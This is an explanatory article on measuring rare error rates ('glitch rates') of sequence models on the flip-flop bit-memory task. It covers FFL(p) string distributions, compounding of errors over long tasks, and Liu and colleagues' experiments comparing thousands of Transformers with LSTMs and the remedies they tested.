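# Stress-testing sequence models by their rare error rates

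## Sequence models, held-out accuracy and the flip-flop task

A sequence model is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes symbols in order and predicts what comes next. Stress-testing such a model by its rare error rate means training it on a small artificial task with unambiguous answers, then measuring how often it answers wrongly on inputs that were very rare in its training data. Researchers use this error rate mainly to compare network designs, because two designs can both score 100% on an ordinary test and still differ greatly in how often they fail on the rare inputs. The practice developed around the flip-flop task, in which a model has to recall a single bit.

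### Next-token prediction

The most familiar sequence models are language models. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. It does this by assigning a probability to every possible next word. In practice, language models use tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. To generate text, the model picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the input and predicts again. The same method works for sequences that aren't human language, even those with a vocabulary of only five symbols.

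A network's predictions depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. At each position in a training sequence, the network outputs probabilities for the next token, and training adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. During training, the network receives the true sequence up to that position, not its own earlier predictions.

### Transformers, recurrent networks and state space models

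A network's architecture is the plan of its computations, fixed before training sets the weights. The architectures relevant here differ in how they carry information from earlier positions in a sequence to later ones.

The Transformer, the standard architecture for large language models, uses attention. It represents each position by a vector and multiplies that vector by three learned matrices. The products are a query, a key and a value. As Jurafsky and Martin set it out, position *i* compares its query with the key of every position *j* up to and including itself, turns the scores into weights, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

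$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here *d<sub>k</sub>* is the length of the query and key vectors. The middle formula is the softmax, which makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. An exponential is never zero, so every earlier position gets some weight, even if it is irrelevant. Each such computation is called an attention head. A Transformer runs several heads in parallel in each layer and stacks many layers.

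The attention scores depend only on the contents of the vectors, so the network needs a position encoding to tell an early token from a late one. The simplest kind adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector. Other kinds use fixed sine and cosine waves, or build the distance between two positions into the scores. Jurafsky and Martin warn that learned vectors for late positions may generalize badly, since few training examples are that long.

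A recurrent network works through the sequence one token at a time and keeps a hidden state, a vector of fixed size that it updates at each step. In the simplest version, Jurafsky and Martin write the update as

$$h_t = g(U h_{t-1} + W x_t)$$

where *x<sub>t</sub>* is the current input, *U* and *W* are learned matrices and *g* is a non-linear function. A Transformer can reach straight back to position 3 from position 500. In a recurrent network, whatever position 3 contributed has to survive 497 updates. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, makes that survival easier. It adds a second store, the cell state, and learned gates that control it. Course material from Aalto University describes the division of labour: an open forget gate and a closed input gate preserve what the cell holds, an open input gate lets new information in,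 and the output gate controls how much of the cell the rest of the network receives. The same material cautions that gates do not guarantee perfect retention. For most language modelling, Transformers have largely replaced LSTMs, as *Structured Recurrent Mixers for Massively Parallelized Sequence Generation* (2026) recounts.

State space models also carry a fixed-size state forward, but update it by linear operations. In outline,

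$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

Because the updates are linear, the hardware can compute all of them for a training sequence in parallel, which is not possible with an ordinary recurrent network. Early models of this kind used the same *A* and *B* at every step. Mamba, which Gu and Dao published in its final form in 2024, makes the update depend on the current token, so the network can store one token and ignore another. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) describes the fixed-size state as a hard bottleneck on information. The bottleneck matters for a long document but hardly for a task with one bit to store. Some designs mix the two approaches. The survey *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026) gives the example of Jamba, which combines attention blocks with Mamba layers.

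### Training distributions, test sets and random seeds

The training distribution is the random process that produces the training examples. Nobody can write this process down for natural text, but for an artificial task it is a few lines of code, from which anyone can work out how often a given kind of input will appear.

A held-out test set contains examples from the training distribution that were not used in training, and held-out accuracy is the share of them that the model answers correctly. An out-of-distribution test takes its examples from a different distribution. Its inputs may be ones that the training distribution could never produce, or ones that it could produce but rarely does. The flip-flop tests use the second kind. These rare inputs form the tail of the training distribution, and a stress distribution is a test distribution that makes them common.

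Training also involves chance. A random seed is the number that starts the computer's random number generator, and it determines the network's initial weights and the order of its training examples. Training runs that differ only in their seed are called replicates, and they produce different models.

### The rule of the flip-flop task

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) introduced the task in its present form in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* and named it after the electronic circuit that stores one bit. A flip-flop string is made up of five kinds of symbol: the instructions w (write), r (read) and i (ignore), and the bits 0 and 1. One bit follows each instruction. The first instruction is a write and the last is a read. The bit after a read must equal the bit after the most recent write. Bits after writes and ignores can be anything.

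By this rule, `w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0` is valid, but `w 0 i 1 w 1 r 0` is not, because the last write before the read stored a 1. The rule applies to a longer string, `w 1 i 0 r 1 i 0 r 1 w 0 i 1 r 0`, as follows.

| Step | Instruction and bit | Stored bit afterwards | Could the bit have been different? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w 1 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | i 0 | 1 | yes |
| 3 | r 1 | 1 | no |
| 4 | i 0 | 1 | yes |
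| 5 | r 1 | 1 | no |
| 6 | w 0 | 0 | yes |
| 7 | i 1 | 0 | yes |
| 8 | r 0 | 0 | no |

A model that copied the nearest earlier bit would get all three reads wrong. The dependency length of a read is the number of instructions between it and the write that determines its answer. It is 1 at step 3, 3 at step 5 and 1 at step 8. This measure slightly overstates the difficulty of some reads. At step 5, for example, the model could also copy the bit from step 3, which is already the right answer. For one of their plots, Liu and colleagues therefore counted the ignore instructions since the most recent write or read.

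The task is realizable, meaning that some setting of the weights solves it without error, for recurrent networks and Transformers alike. It is easy to picture how an LSTM could do it, with the input gate open at writes and closed otherwise. For the Transformer, Liu and colleagues prove that two layers with one attention head each are enough. In their construction the first layer marks every w and the bit right after it. In the second layer, a read gives each earlier position *j* the score

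$$c\left(m_j + \frac{j}{T}\right)$$

where *m<sub>j</sub>* is 1 for a marked position and 0 for any other, *T* is the length of the string and *c* is a constant. The mark is worth more than any difference in position, so marked positions outscore all the rest. Among the marked positions, the term *j/T* favours the latest, which is the bit after the last write. The lead over the runner-up is only *c/T*, however, so *c* has to be large before the softmax puts nearly all its weight on the right place. The proof establishes that suitable weights exist. Whether training finds them is a separate matter, and the one that the experiments address.

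### Random flip-flop strings: FFL(p)

Training or testing a model on the task also requires a rule for generating strings. The distribution FFL(*p*) generates flip-flop strings of 512 tokens, and therefore 256 instructions. The first instruction is always a write and the last is always a read. Each of the 254 in between is independently an ignore with probability *p*, a write with probability (1 − *p*)/2, or a read with probability (1 − *p*)/2. The bits after writes and ignores are fair coin flips. Liu and colleagues define the distribution more generally, allowing the length and the three probabilities to vary.

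Such a string is stored as text like `w1i1w0i0…`. Co-author Cyril Zhang's account, cyrilzhang, posted usage notes with the public data set. These notes convert w, r, i, 0 and 1 to the token numbers 0 to 4, in that order, so the network receives this string as 0, 4, 2, 4, 0, 3, 2, 3 and so on.

Liu and colleagues trained their models on FFL(0.8) and drew the held-out test from the same distribution. They stress-tested the models on a sparse set from FFL(0.98) and a dense set from FFL(0.1). The two right-hand columns below are calculated from the definition.

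| Distribution | Use | Write / read / ignore | Average reads per string | Average dependency length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFL(0.8) | training, held-out test | 10% / 10% / 80% | 26.4 | about 9 |
| FFL(0.98) | sparse set | 1% / 1% / 98% | 3.5 | about 71 |
| FFL(0.1) | dense set | 45% / 45% / 10% | 115.3 | about 1.2 |

All three distributions give every valid string of 512 tokens some probability above zero. What changes between them is how often each kind of string turns up, and the change is drastic. Counting backwards from a read, each instruction fails to be a write with probability (1 + *p*)/2. For a read far enough into the string, the chance that at least *k* instructions separate it from its write is therefore

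$$\left(\frac{1+p}{2}\right)^{k}$$

Under the training distribution, a dependency length of 100 or more has a probability of 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or about one in 38,000. In the sparse set, the probability is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or more than one in three. Dependencies in the dense set are short, but a typical string contains about 115 writes, compared with about 26 in a training string, so the model must pick out the relevant write from far more candidates. A training string with that many writes is possible but will never occur in practice.

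### Scoring, glitches and glitch rates

Liu and colleagues distinguish two modes of the task. In the generative or "noisy" mode, the model predicts every next token, as in ordinary language modelling. Most of those tokens are random. Of the 511 predictions in a string from FFL(0.8), only about 26 are answers to reads, and even a perfect model gets half of the bits after writes and ignores wrong. Accuracy over all tokens is therefore a nearly useless measure of memory. In the deterministic or "clean" mode, the model is trained and scored only on the bits that follow a read, each of which has exactly one right value. The main results come from the clean mode. Liu and colleagues point out in later lecture slides that this mode keeps irrelevant tokens out of the training signal. In smaller experiments, they saw similar failures in the noisy mode.

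"Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling" introduced the term "attention glitch" for the errors that its Transformers made on reads. The shorter term *glitch* applies to any architecture and means a sporadic wrong answer on a task that the architecture can represent and that the model otherwise gets right. Errors are not glitches if the network is too small to store a bit, or if it has not finished learning the task and answers reads at random.

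The glitch rate is the number of glitches divided by the number of scored predictions, on a stated test distribution:

$$\text{glitch rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers to reads}}{\text{all reads scored}}$$

In the clean mode, the glitch rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of reads, not the number of strings. The sparse set in the main experiments had 353,875 reads across 100,000 strings, so a model with 35 wrong answers would have a glitch rate of about one in 10,000. A glitch rate means little without its test distribution, because the same model can make no errors on FFL(0.8) and many on FFL(0.98).

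In 2023, Liu and colleagues found sporadic errors in Transformers but none in a small LSTM, and recommended that researchers measure glitch rates as a "stress test" for new sequence architectures. They offered the flip-flop task as a complement to broader benchmarks of long-range memory and reasoning. Researchers can adjust its difficulty by changing the string length and the share of each instruction.

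## How high held-out accuracy can hide a tail of failures

An error rate averages over inputs, weighting each kind by how often it occurs, so a model can fail badly on a rare kind of input while its overall score barely changes. For the flip-flop task, the size of this effect is easy to calculate from the definition of FFL(*p*).

### The error rate as a weighted sum

Sort the reads of a flip-flop distribution *D* into kinds that do not overlap, for example by dependency length. Let *P<sub>D</sub>*(*k*) be the share of reads that belong to kind *k*, and let *ε<sub>k</sub>* be the share of those reads that the model answers wrongly. The glitch rate on *D* is then

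$$\varepsilon_D = \sum_k P_D(k)\,\varepsilon_k$$

Since *ε<sub>k</sub>* is at most 1, each kind adds at most its own frequency to the sum. If one read in 100,000 belongs to some kind, a model could get every such read wrong and still score 99.999%.

Rare errors may also not appear at all in a finite test set. With *N* scored reads, the expected number of errors from kind *k* is *N* × *P<sub>D</sub>*(*k*) × *ε<sub>k</sub>*. If that number is 0.01, at least 99 out of 100 test sets will contain no errors from kind *k*, and a model with no other faults will score exactly 100% on them.

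A model's overall error rate does not reveal its error rate on each input. A model with an error rate of 0.1% may fail one time in a thousand on every input, or it may fail every time on one input in a thousand. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions. An agent that fails predictably on particular tasks can have the same mean success rate as one that fails at random. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) found a case of predictable failure by examining errors on 15 older benchmarks. When asked which of two events came second, several leading models of the time named the first one more than 85% of the time. Such questions must have been uncommon in the benchmarks, since the models still scored well overall.

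Before the flip-flop experiments, *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) tested how well language models estimate the probability of rare sentences. LeBrun and colleagues needed a language whose true probabilities they could compute, so they trained a Transformer on 1.5 million English sentences and used its output as the target language. They then trained new Transformers and LSTMs on a million sequences from this language and compared the new models' probabilities with the true ones on 500,000 more. Both architectures gave the sequences too little probability, especially the rarest ones. Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a language model predicts unseen text, does not reveal this pattern because it is an average. More training data reduced the shortfall but did not remove it. However, these errors in probability do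 not necessarily lead to wrong answers.

### Reads with a gap of 100 or more

In FFL(0.8), a read at instruction 102 or later has a 0.9<sup>100</sup> chance, or about 2.7 in 100,000, of a dependency length of at least 100. Earlier reads can't have one that long because they are too close to the first instruction, which is a write. Instructions 102 to 255 are each a read with probability 0.1, and instruction 256 is always a read, so a string has on average 154 × 0.1 + 1 = 16.4 of these late reads, out of 26.4 reads in all.

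The table applies the calculation to two of the test sets Liu and colleagues used. The held-out set had 1,000 strings with 26,508 reads, and the sparse set had 100,000 strings with 353,875 reads. The last two rows are for a hypothetical model that gets 1% of the long-gap reads wrong and makes no other errors.

| | Held-out set, FFL(0.8) | Sparse set, FFL(0.98) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one instruction is not a write | 0.9 | 0.99 |
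| Chance of 100 in a row without a write | 0.0000266 | 0.366 |
| Late reads per string | 16.4 | 2.54 |
| Long-gap reads per string | 0.000436 | 0.93 |
| Long-gap reads expected in the test set | 0.44 | about 93,000 |
| Share of all reads | about 1 in 61,000 | 26% |
| Wrong answers expected | 0.0044 | about 930 |
| Glitch rate | 1.65 in 10 million | 0.26% |

The model's two glitch rates differ by a factor of about 16,000. On average, a single error would appear in about 230 held-out sets of this size.

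Even a model that got *every* long-gap read wrong would usually pass the held-out test, because about 80% of held-out sets with 1,000 strings contain no long-gap reads. This figure accounts for clustering. Once 100 instructions have gone by without a write, every read before the next write counts as long-gap, so these reads come in clusters of about two on average.

The same scarcity affects training. In the standard recipe of Liu and colleagues, a model trains on 10,000 batches of 16 strings, or about 4.2 million reads. Only about 70 of those reads would have a gap of 100 or more. A model that erred on 1% of them would make less than one such error, on average, during training, so the training data contains very little to correct the fault.

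The table simplifies by using the same 1% for both sets. Of the gaps that are at least 100 long, fewer than one in 250 reach 150 in FFL(0.8), compared with about half in the sparse set. If errors become more likely with distance, the real contrast is larger than the table shows.

### Compounding, repeated use and changed inputs

For a single answer, an error rate of one in six million is usually harmless. It matters more when a task consists of many steps. Suppose that each of *n* steps goes wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others, and that one wrong step spoils the result. The probability of success is then

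$$(1-e)^n$$

| Error rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | about 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% | about 0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to ask how long a task a model can finish with a given success rate *s*. Under the same assumptions, the answer is

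$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1-e)}$$

For a 50% chance of finishing a task without an error, this gives a length of about 69 steps at an error rate of 1% per step, 693 at 0.1% and 6,931 at 0.01%. Raising accuracy from 99.9% to 99.99% looks like a negligible gain on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long with the same odds.

Sinha and colleagues also tested models on a task with easy steps and a plan provided. Each model received a dictionary that paired words with integers. At every turn it got one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest models were close to perfect on the first step. But without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, dropped below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. Models that reason before answering did far better, and GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single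 turn. Long tasks evidently revealed differences between the models that the first step had not.

Large-scale use has a similar effect even when the uses have nothing to do with each other. If query *i* leads to a failure with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* queries is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models answer billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A failure that occurs once in a million queries has a 0.1% chance of appearing in a 1,000-query test. In a billion queries, it will occur about 1,000 times.

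Compounding and scale increase the number of chances to fail, but a change in the inputs raises the error rate itself by altering the weights *P<sub>D</sub>*(*k*). In the worked case, the imaginary model's error rate rose from 1.65 in 10 million reads to 0.26% solely because the share of long gaps increased. Its held-out score did not reveal this risk, because the test contained too few reads with long gaps to estimate the error rate on them.

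### When errors are unequal or come together

The formula (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup> has well-known weaknesses as a description of language models. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only a few tokens in a long text are decisive. They cite a measurement in which about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. The other tokens follow from grammar and the nearby words, and become more predictable as the text goes on. Their two-rate model gives the *k* key tokens one error rate and the remaining *n* − *k* tokens a much lower one:

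$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

They also assume that *k* grows more slowly than *n*. If *k* grows like the logarithm of *n*, the chance of a correct text falls only as a power of the length. If *k* levels off, and the error rate of the other tokens goes to zero as they expect, the chance stops falling.

This argument depends almost entirely on the slow growth of *k*. When error rates are small, the chance that every token is correct depends almost entirely on the sum of the error rates, so it hardly matters how the risk is distributed among the tokens. Suppose 9% of the tokens in a 10,000-token text are key tokens with an error rate of 1%, and the rest have an error rate of one in a million. The chance that the whole text is correct is about 0.012%, and a uniform error rate with the same average gives practically the same result. If only 100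 of the tokens are key tokens, the chance is 36%. Arbuzov and colleagues offer the slow growth as a hypothesis, and acknowledge that nobody has measured *k* and both error rates together on one benchmark.

The assumption that errors are independent is easier to drop. A follow-up, *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026), defines each error rate as the chance of failing at a decision *given that* all earlier ones were right. The chances of getting each decision right then multiply whether or not errors are independent. Dependence matters when the calculation starts from an average error rate. Over 1,000 steps with an average error rate of 0.1%, independent errors leave a 37% chance of a flawless run. If the same number of errors comes in bursts of ten, there are a tenth as many bursts as errors, and the chance rises to about 90%.

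Dependence can also make long tasks harder than the formula implies. Sinha and colleagues found that models made more mistakes when the conversation already contained mistakes, although reasoning models were largely unaffected. These follow-on errors do not change the chance of a flawless run, because they occur only in runs that already contain a mistake. But even when the researchers supplied an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so the risk per step rose as the task got longer. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) proposes a mechanism with a similar consequence, in which small errors in attention add up until they cross a threshold.

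The compounding argument still holds for decisive steps. If their number grows in proportion to the length of the task and their error rate does not fall, the chance of success declines exponentially. Arbuzov and colleagues (2026) accept that reliability remains hard where the number of hard decisions grows with the task, as in long chains of inference. Flip-flop strings are of this type by construction, because every read is a decisive step and about a tenth of the instructions in FFL(0.8) are reads, however long the string. However, the model always receives the true string, so a wrong answer at one read does not corrupt the next. The glitch rate therefore measures the risk at each decisive step but not how far an error would spread.

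### Whether to demand 100% accuracy

Liu and colleagues count any flip-flop model with less than 100% accuracy as making reasoning errors. They call this an "L<sub>∞</sub>" objective, after the norm that measures a list of numbers by its largest entry. By this standard, a model fails if any *ε<sub>k</sub>* in the weighted sum is above zero, however small the frequency that multiplies it.

On most benchmarks this would be an unreasonable demand, because some of the official answers are wrong. According to Vendrow and colleagues, researchers tend to retire a benchmark once models reach 90% to 95% accuracy, and blame the remaining errors on faulty questions and labels. The team cleaned up parts of 15 such benchmarks and found that, on most of them, faulty items accounted for more than half of the apparent failures. But on most of the cleaned benchmarks, no model they tested, all current in January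 2025, got everything right. A synthetic task doesn't need this cleaning, because its rule determines every answer. It also avoids a scoring problem that Yang and Hou (2026) describe in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, where a single accuracy figure lumps wrong answers together with unfinished and unreadable ones.

The obvious objection to requiring zero errors is that no deployed system meets that standard, and engineers don't ask for it. They set target error rates based on the consequences of failure. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and an industrial standard, SIL 4, that requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000. Severity also matters for AI agents, since most of their failures are benign and a few are catastrophic, according to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*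 (2026). A zero-error standard ignores this difference. It is also impossible to verify, because a system with a small error rate can pass a finite test without errors.

Liu and colleagues defend the strict standard by arguing that errors accumulate when a flip-flop is part of a larger computation. If a computation depends on 10,000 correct recalls of a stored bit and may fail at most once in 1,000 runs, each recall can go wrong at most about once in 10 million times. An error rate of one in 100,000, which most tests would not detect, would make the computation fail in nearly 10% of runs.

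A theorem that Krohn and Rhodes published in 1965 gives a mathematical reason to think of flip-flops as components. It shows that a cascade of flip-flops with a fixed number of levels can imitate any finite-state machine from a large class. A finite-state machine is always in one of a limited number of states and moves between them as it reads symbols. The class excludes machines that have to cycle through states, such as one that tracks whether a count is odd or even. The theorem doesn't establish whether trained language models contain anything like flip-flops, which is an empirical question.

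Engineers also have another way to cope with unreliable parts, which is redundancy. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. With 20 disks the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and a model with a 1% error rate per move should fail after about 100. Their system asked for each move separately, sampled several answers, and accepted one only when it was *k* votes ahead of every other. If there is a single wrong alternative, the chance that it wins the vote is

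$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-e}{e}\right)^{k}}$$

At *e* = 1% and *k* = 4, this comes to about one in 100 million, which leaves roughly a 1% chance of an error anywhere in the solution. So a well-designed system can still succeed at an error rate that would make failure almost certain under (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

But voting helps only if the errors vary from one sample to the next and the step is visible from outside, so that the system can repeat it. A flip-flop model that always outputs the likelier bit gives the same wrong answer to the same string every time. And if a network recalls a bit as part of computing a single token, there is no intermediate answer to vote on. Liu and colleagues similarly point out that written reasoning can spell out the steps of a problem, but a flip-flop operation may be part of a step that cannot be divided further.

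The component argument is a convincing case for very low error rates in parts that a computation reuses many times and cannot check. It does not strictly require zero, since the acceptable rate depends on the number of uses. The better reason to look for zero errors on the flip-flop task is that the task is realizable and its answers are certain, so any repeatable error shows that training did not arrive at the exact rule. But requiring 100% accuracy to pass discards too much information, because a model that errs once in a thousand reads and one that errs once in ten million both fail. The glitch rate preserves that difference. Another graded measure, the zero-error horizon of *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026), records the largest problem size up to which a model makes no mistakes.

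## What 10,625 Transformers did on the flip-flop task

Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 Transformers and a smaller number of LSTMs for their flip-flop experiment, presented at NeurIPS 2023. They then checked whether models with perfect held-out accuracy also got the rare inputs right. The LSTMs did, but most of the Transformers did not. Most of the runs were spent looking for a remedy.

### Models, training and test sets

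The baseline Transformer has 6 layers, vectors of width 512 and 8 attention heads per layer, for a total of 19 million weights. Liu and colleagues wanted a network with roughly the proportions of a real language model but small enough to train thousands of times. One run took about ten minutes on a single graphics processor, so 10,625 runs would take about 1,770 processor-hours at that pace. These models were small even in 2023. GPT-NeoX, an open language model from 2022, has 20 billion weights, about a thousand times as many as the baseline.

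Each baseline run trained for 10,000 steps on 16 new strings per step from FFL(0.8), or 160,000 strings and about 82 million tokens in total. AdamW, a common optimizer for language models, used the prediction errors to update the weights. Its learning rate, which scales those updates, rose to 0.0003 over the first 50 steps and then fell steadily to zero.

After training, every model answered the same three test sets:

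| Test set | Strings | Scored reads | Glitch rate if one answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out, FFL(0.8) | 1,000 | 26,508 | 38 in a million |
| Sparse, FFL(0.98) | 100,000 | 353,875 | 2.8 in a million |
| Dense, FFL(0.1) | 3,000 | 345,781 | 2.9 in a million |

The dense set needs far fewer strings because each string has so many reads. All models were tested on the same strings, so no model's score could benefit from an easier sample.

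Liu and colleagues trained 500 replicates of the baseline and at least 25 of each variant, so the 10,625 models cover at most 405 variants. The variants include 64 network sizes, which combine 2 to 8 layers, widths from 128 to 1,024, and 2 to 16 heads. The largest has 101 million weights.

The strings are public, so anyone can rerun the experiment on the same data. Liu and colleagues give the size of the training set as 16 million strings, but the usage notes from cyrilzhang list 1.6 million. The file size supports the smaller number. The notes give 918,480,000 bytes for the whole data set, which is exactly 516 bytes per string if there are 1.78 million strings (1.6 million for training and 180,000 for testing). The 1.6 million training strings are just enough for the longest runs on fresh data, which used ten times as many strings as the baseline.

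### No held-out errors, but erratic errors on the tails

All but a few runs ended with exactly zero error on the held-out set. The exceptions had not finished learning the task, either because the network had only two layers, which is enough in theory, or because the training settings were bad. Since almost every score was identical, the held-out test could not rank the models, so Liu and colleagues left it out of their comparisons.

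The same models made errors on both the sparse and the dense set. They got most reads right, even in the sparse strings, so the failures were sporadic. When Liu and colleagues sorted one baseline model's wrong answers by the number of ignore instructions since the last write or read, they found errors spread over many distances, with no single cutoff beyond which the model broke down.

Glitch rates varied so much between replicates that Liu and colleagues plotted them on logarithmic axes starting at one in 100,000. Most runs made errors on a tail, but some made none. To find out where the variation came from, they trained the baseline with every combination of five data seeds and five model seeds. The data seed determined which strings a run saw and in what order, and the model seed determined its starting weights. Changing either seed changed the outcome, and it was unclear from the 25 runs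 which mattered more.

The sparse error also kept rising and falling within a single run after the held-out error had levelled off. Liu and colleagues measured it every 100 steps on the first 1,000 strings of the sparse set, which contain about 3,500 reads. These interim tests are coarse, because one wrong answer amounts to about 0.03%, and Liu and colleagues used them only to show the instability. But they imply that a model's glitch rate depends partly on the step at which training stops.

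A single run is a poor basis for judging an architecture, because a good seed can make the worse of two designs look better. Saving the checkpoint with the lowest stress-test error would also make a design look better than it is, since this favors checkpoints that did well by chance and scores the model on the same strings used to select it.

The glitches also occurred when the memory held more than one bit. In a side experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced the two possible values with larger sets of up to 256 values, and in most cases the glitches became more frequent.

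### An LSTM with a twentieth of the training

The LSTM had one layer, a hidden state of width 128 and 133,000 weights, less than a hundredth as many as the baseline Transformer. Liu and colleagues trained it for 500 steps instead of 10,000, with the same optimizer settings. After training, it made no errors on the rare inputs in any of the 100 runs. In smaller experiments, LSTMs with up to four layers and widths of up to 8,192 also made no errors, so the result does not depend on the network being small.

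The LSTM trained on 8,000 strings from FFL(0.8). On average, those strings would contain only three or four reads with a gap of 100 or more, and about one run in six would have none. The sparse set has about 93,000 such reads. The LSTM had also never seen anything like a dense string, which has more than four times as many writes as an average training string.

So the LSTM can't have learned to handle long gaps from examples of them. It must have learned an update that works equally well after 5 instructions or 200, as one would hope from a network that applies the same update at every step. The Transformer baseline saw 20 times as many examples and usually learned something less exact.

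### Training on the rare strings

The most direct remedy is to put the rare strings into the training data. Liu and colleagues trained the baseline architecture on an equal mixture of three flip-flop distributions, including FFL(0.98) and FFL(0.1). This worked far better than anything else they tried on a Transformer. Error rates fell sharply on all three distributions, and in 6 of 25 runs they found no errors. Training longer on the mixture, with either new or repeated strings, reduced the share of runs with many errors.

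The paper's main text gives the third distribution as FFL(0.9), but its appendix gives it as FFL(0.8). The expected counts show that the difference is small for long gaps. These counts are based on the assumption that a run on the mixture used 160,000 strings, like the baseline.

| Training data | Reads with a gap of 100 or more |
|---|---|
| 160,000 strings from FFL(0.8), the baseline | about 70 |
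| 1.6 million strings from FFL(0.8) | about 700 |
| Mixture with FFL(0.8) | about 49,600 |
| Mixture with FFL(0.9) | about 52,400 |

In both versions, nearly all the long gaps in the mixture come from the FFL(0.98) strings. The discrepancy matters more to someone repeating the experiment, because only the appendix version includes the distribution of the held-out test.

A mixture with equal numbers of each type of string has unequal numbers of reads from each type. In the appendix version, dense strings supply about 79% of the reads and sparse strings 2.4%, but the mixture still has about 700 times as many long-gap reads as the baseline data.

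Training on longer-tailed data still left errors in 19 of the 25 runs. Liu and colleagues describe it as working "near-perfectly" in their results section, which is more accurate than their conclusion that only recurrence and longer-tailed data "work perfectly". In later lecture slides, they treat training on longer-tailed data as the performance ceiling for the other remedies, and add that even a few rare samples can help.

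### More data, more steps and larger networks

A researcher who doesn't know which inputs are rare can still train for longer or on more data. Liu and colleagues trained the baseline for 3 and 10 times as many steps, either on new FFL(0.8) strings or on repeated passes over the same ones. Both methods lowered the error rate on the sparse set but raised it on the dense set. The improvements were orders of magnitude smaller than those from the mixture.

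The weak effect is less surprising given how few long-gap reads the extra data adds. Ten times as much ordinary data raises their number from about 70 to about 700, which is still a seventieth of what the mixture contains, and repeating old strings adds no new cases. More data from FFL(0.8) also provides almost no examples of the dense tail, because a string with 115 writes lies about 18 standard deviations above the average. This explains why the dense errors did not improve, but not why they got worse. One possibility is that longer training fits the network more closely to strings with about 26 writes.

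The glitch rate did not consistently rise or fall with the number of layers, the width or the number of heads. Liu and colleagues tested 64 network sizes in the main sweep, plus a few larger networks with up to 16 layers of width 1,024. They list network size among the resources that help, but their own detailed comparison hardly supports this. These networks are all tiny by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about models thousands of times larger.

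### Dropout, position encodings and sharper attention

The remaining remedies change the network or the way it learns, while keeping the training data the same. The most effective one for long gaps was dropout, which sets a random share of a network's internal numbers to zero at each training step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. Liu and colleagues applied it to the attention weights, the feedforward layers that follow attention, and the embeddings, which are the vectors that represent the input tokens. Only embedding dropout gave a very large gain, cutting sparse errors by about two orders of magnitude when half of the embedding values were dropped.

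For the dense set, the position encoding mattered most. Liu and colleagues compared learned position vectors with alternatives including fixed sine and cosine waves; RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position; and ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. Encodings without trainable weights reduced dense errors but gave no clear benefit on sparse strings.

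Attention sharpening was a less standard idea. The attention in the trained models was often diffuse, so Liu and colleagues added a penalty for spread-out attention to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. One version uses the entropy of the attention weights:

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction loss} + \lambda \bar{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_j \alpha_j \ln \alpha_j$$

Here $\bar{H}$ is the average of *H* over all attention heads, and *λ* sets the penalty's strength. A head's entropy is about 4.6 when it divides its attention equally among 100 positions and zero when it puts all its attention on one. Two other versions reward a large Euclidean norm of the attention weights or a large maximum weight. The researchers tried strengths from 0.01 to 30 and several schedules, some of which started the penalty only after 2,000 or 5,000 steps.

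Sharpening lowered the error rate about tenfold. It made attention more concentrated, but sometimes on the wrong position. Different learning rates and optimizer settings brought no significant improvement. Changing the temperature of the softmax, which makes attention uniformly sharper or flatter, mostly made results worse.

| Change | Sparse set | Dense set |
|---|---|---|
| Rare strings in the training data | largest reduction for a Transformer | largest reduction for a Transformer |
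| 3 or 10 times the data or steps | modest improvement | worse |
| Larger or smaller network | no consistent trend | no consistent trend |
| Embedding dropout of 0.5 | about 100 times fewer errors | less help than fixed position encodings |
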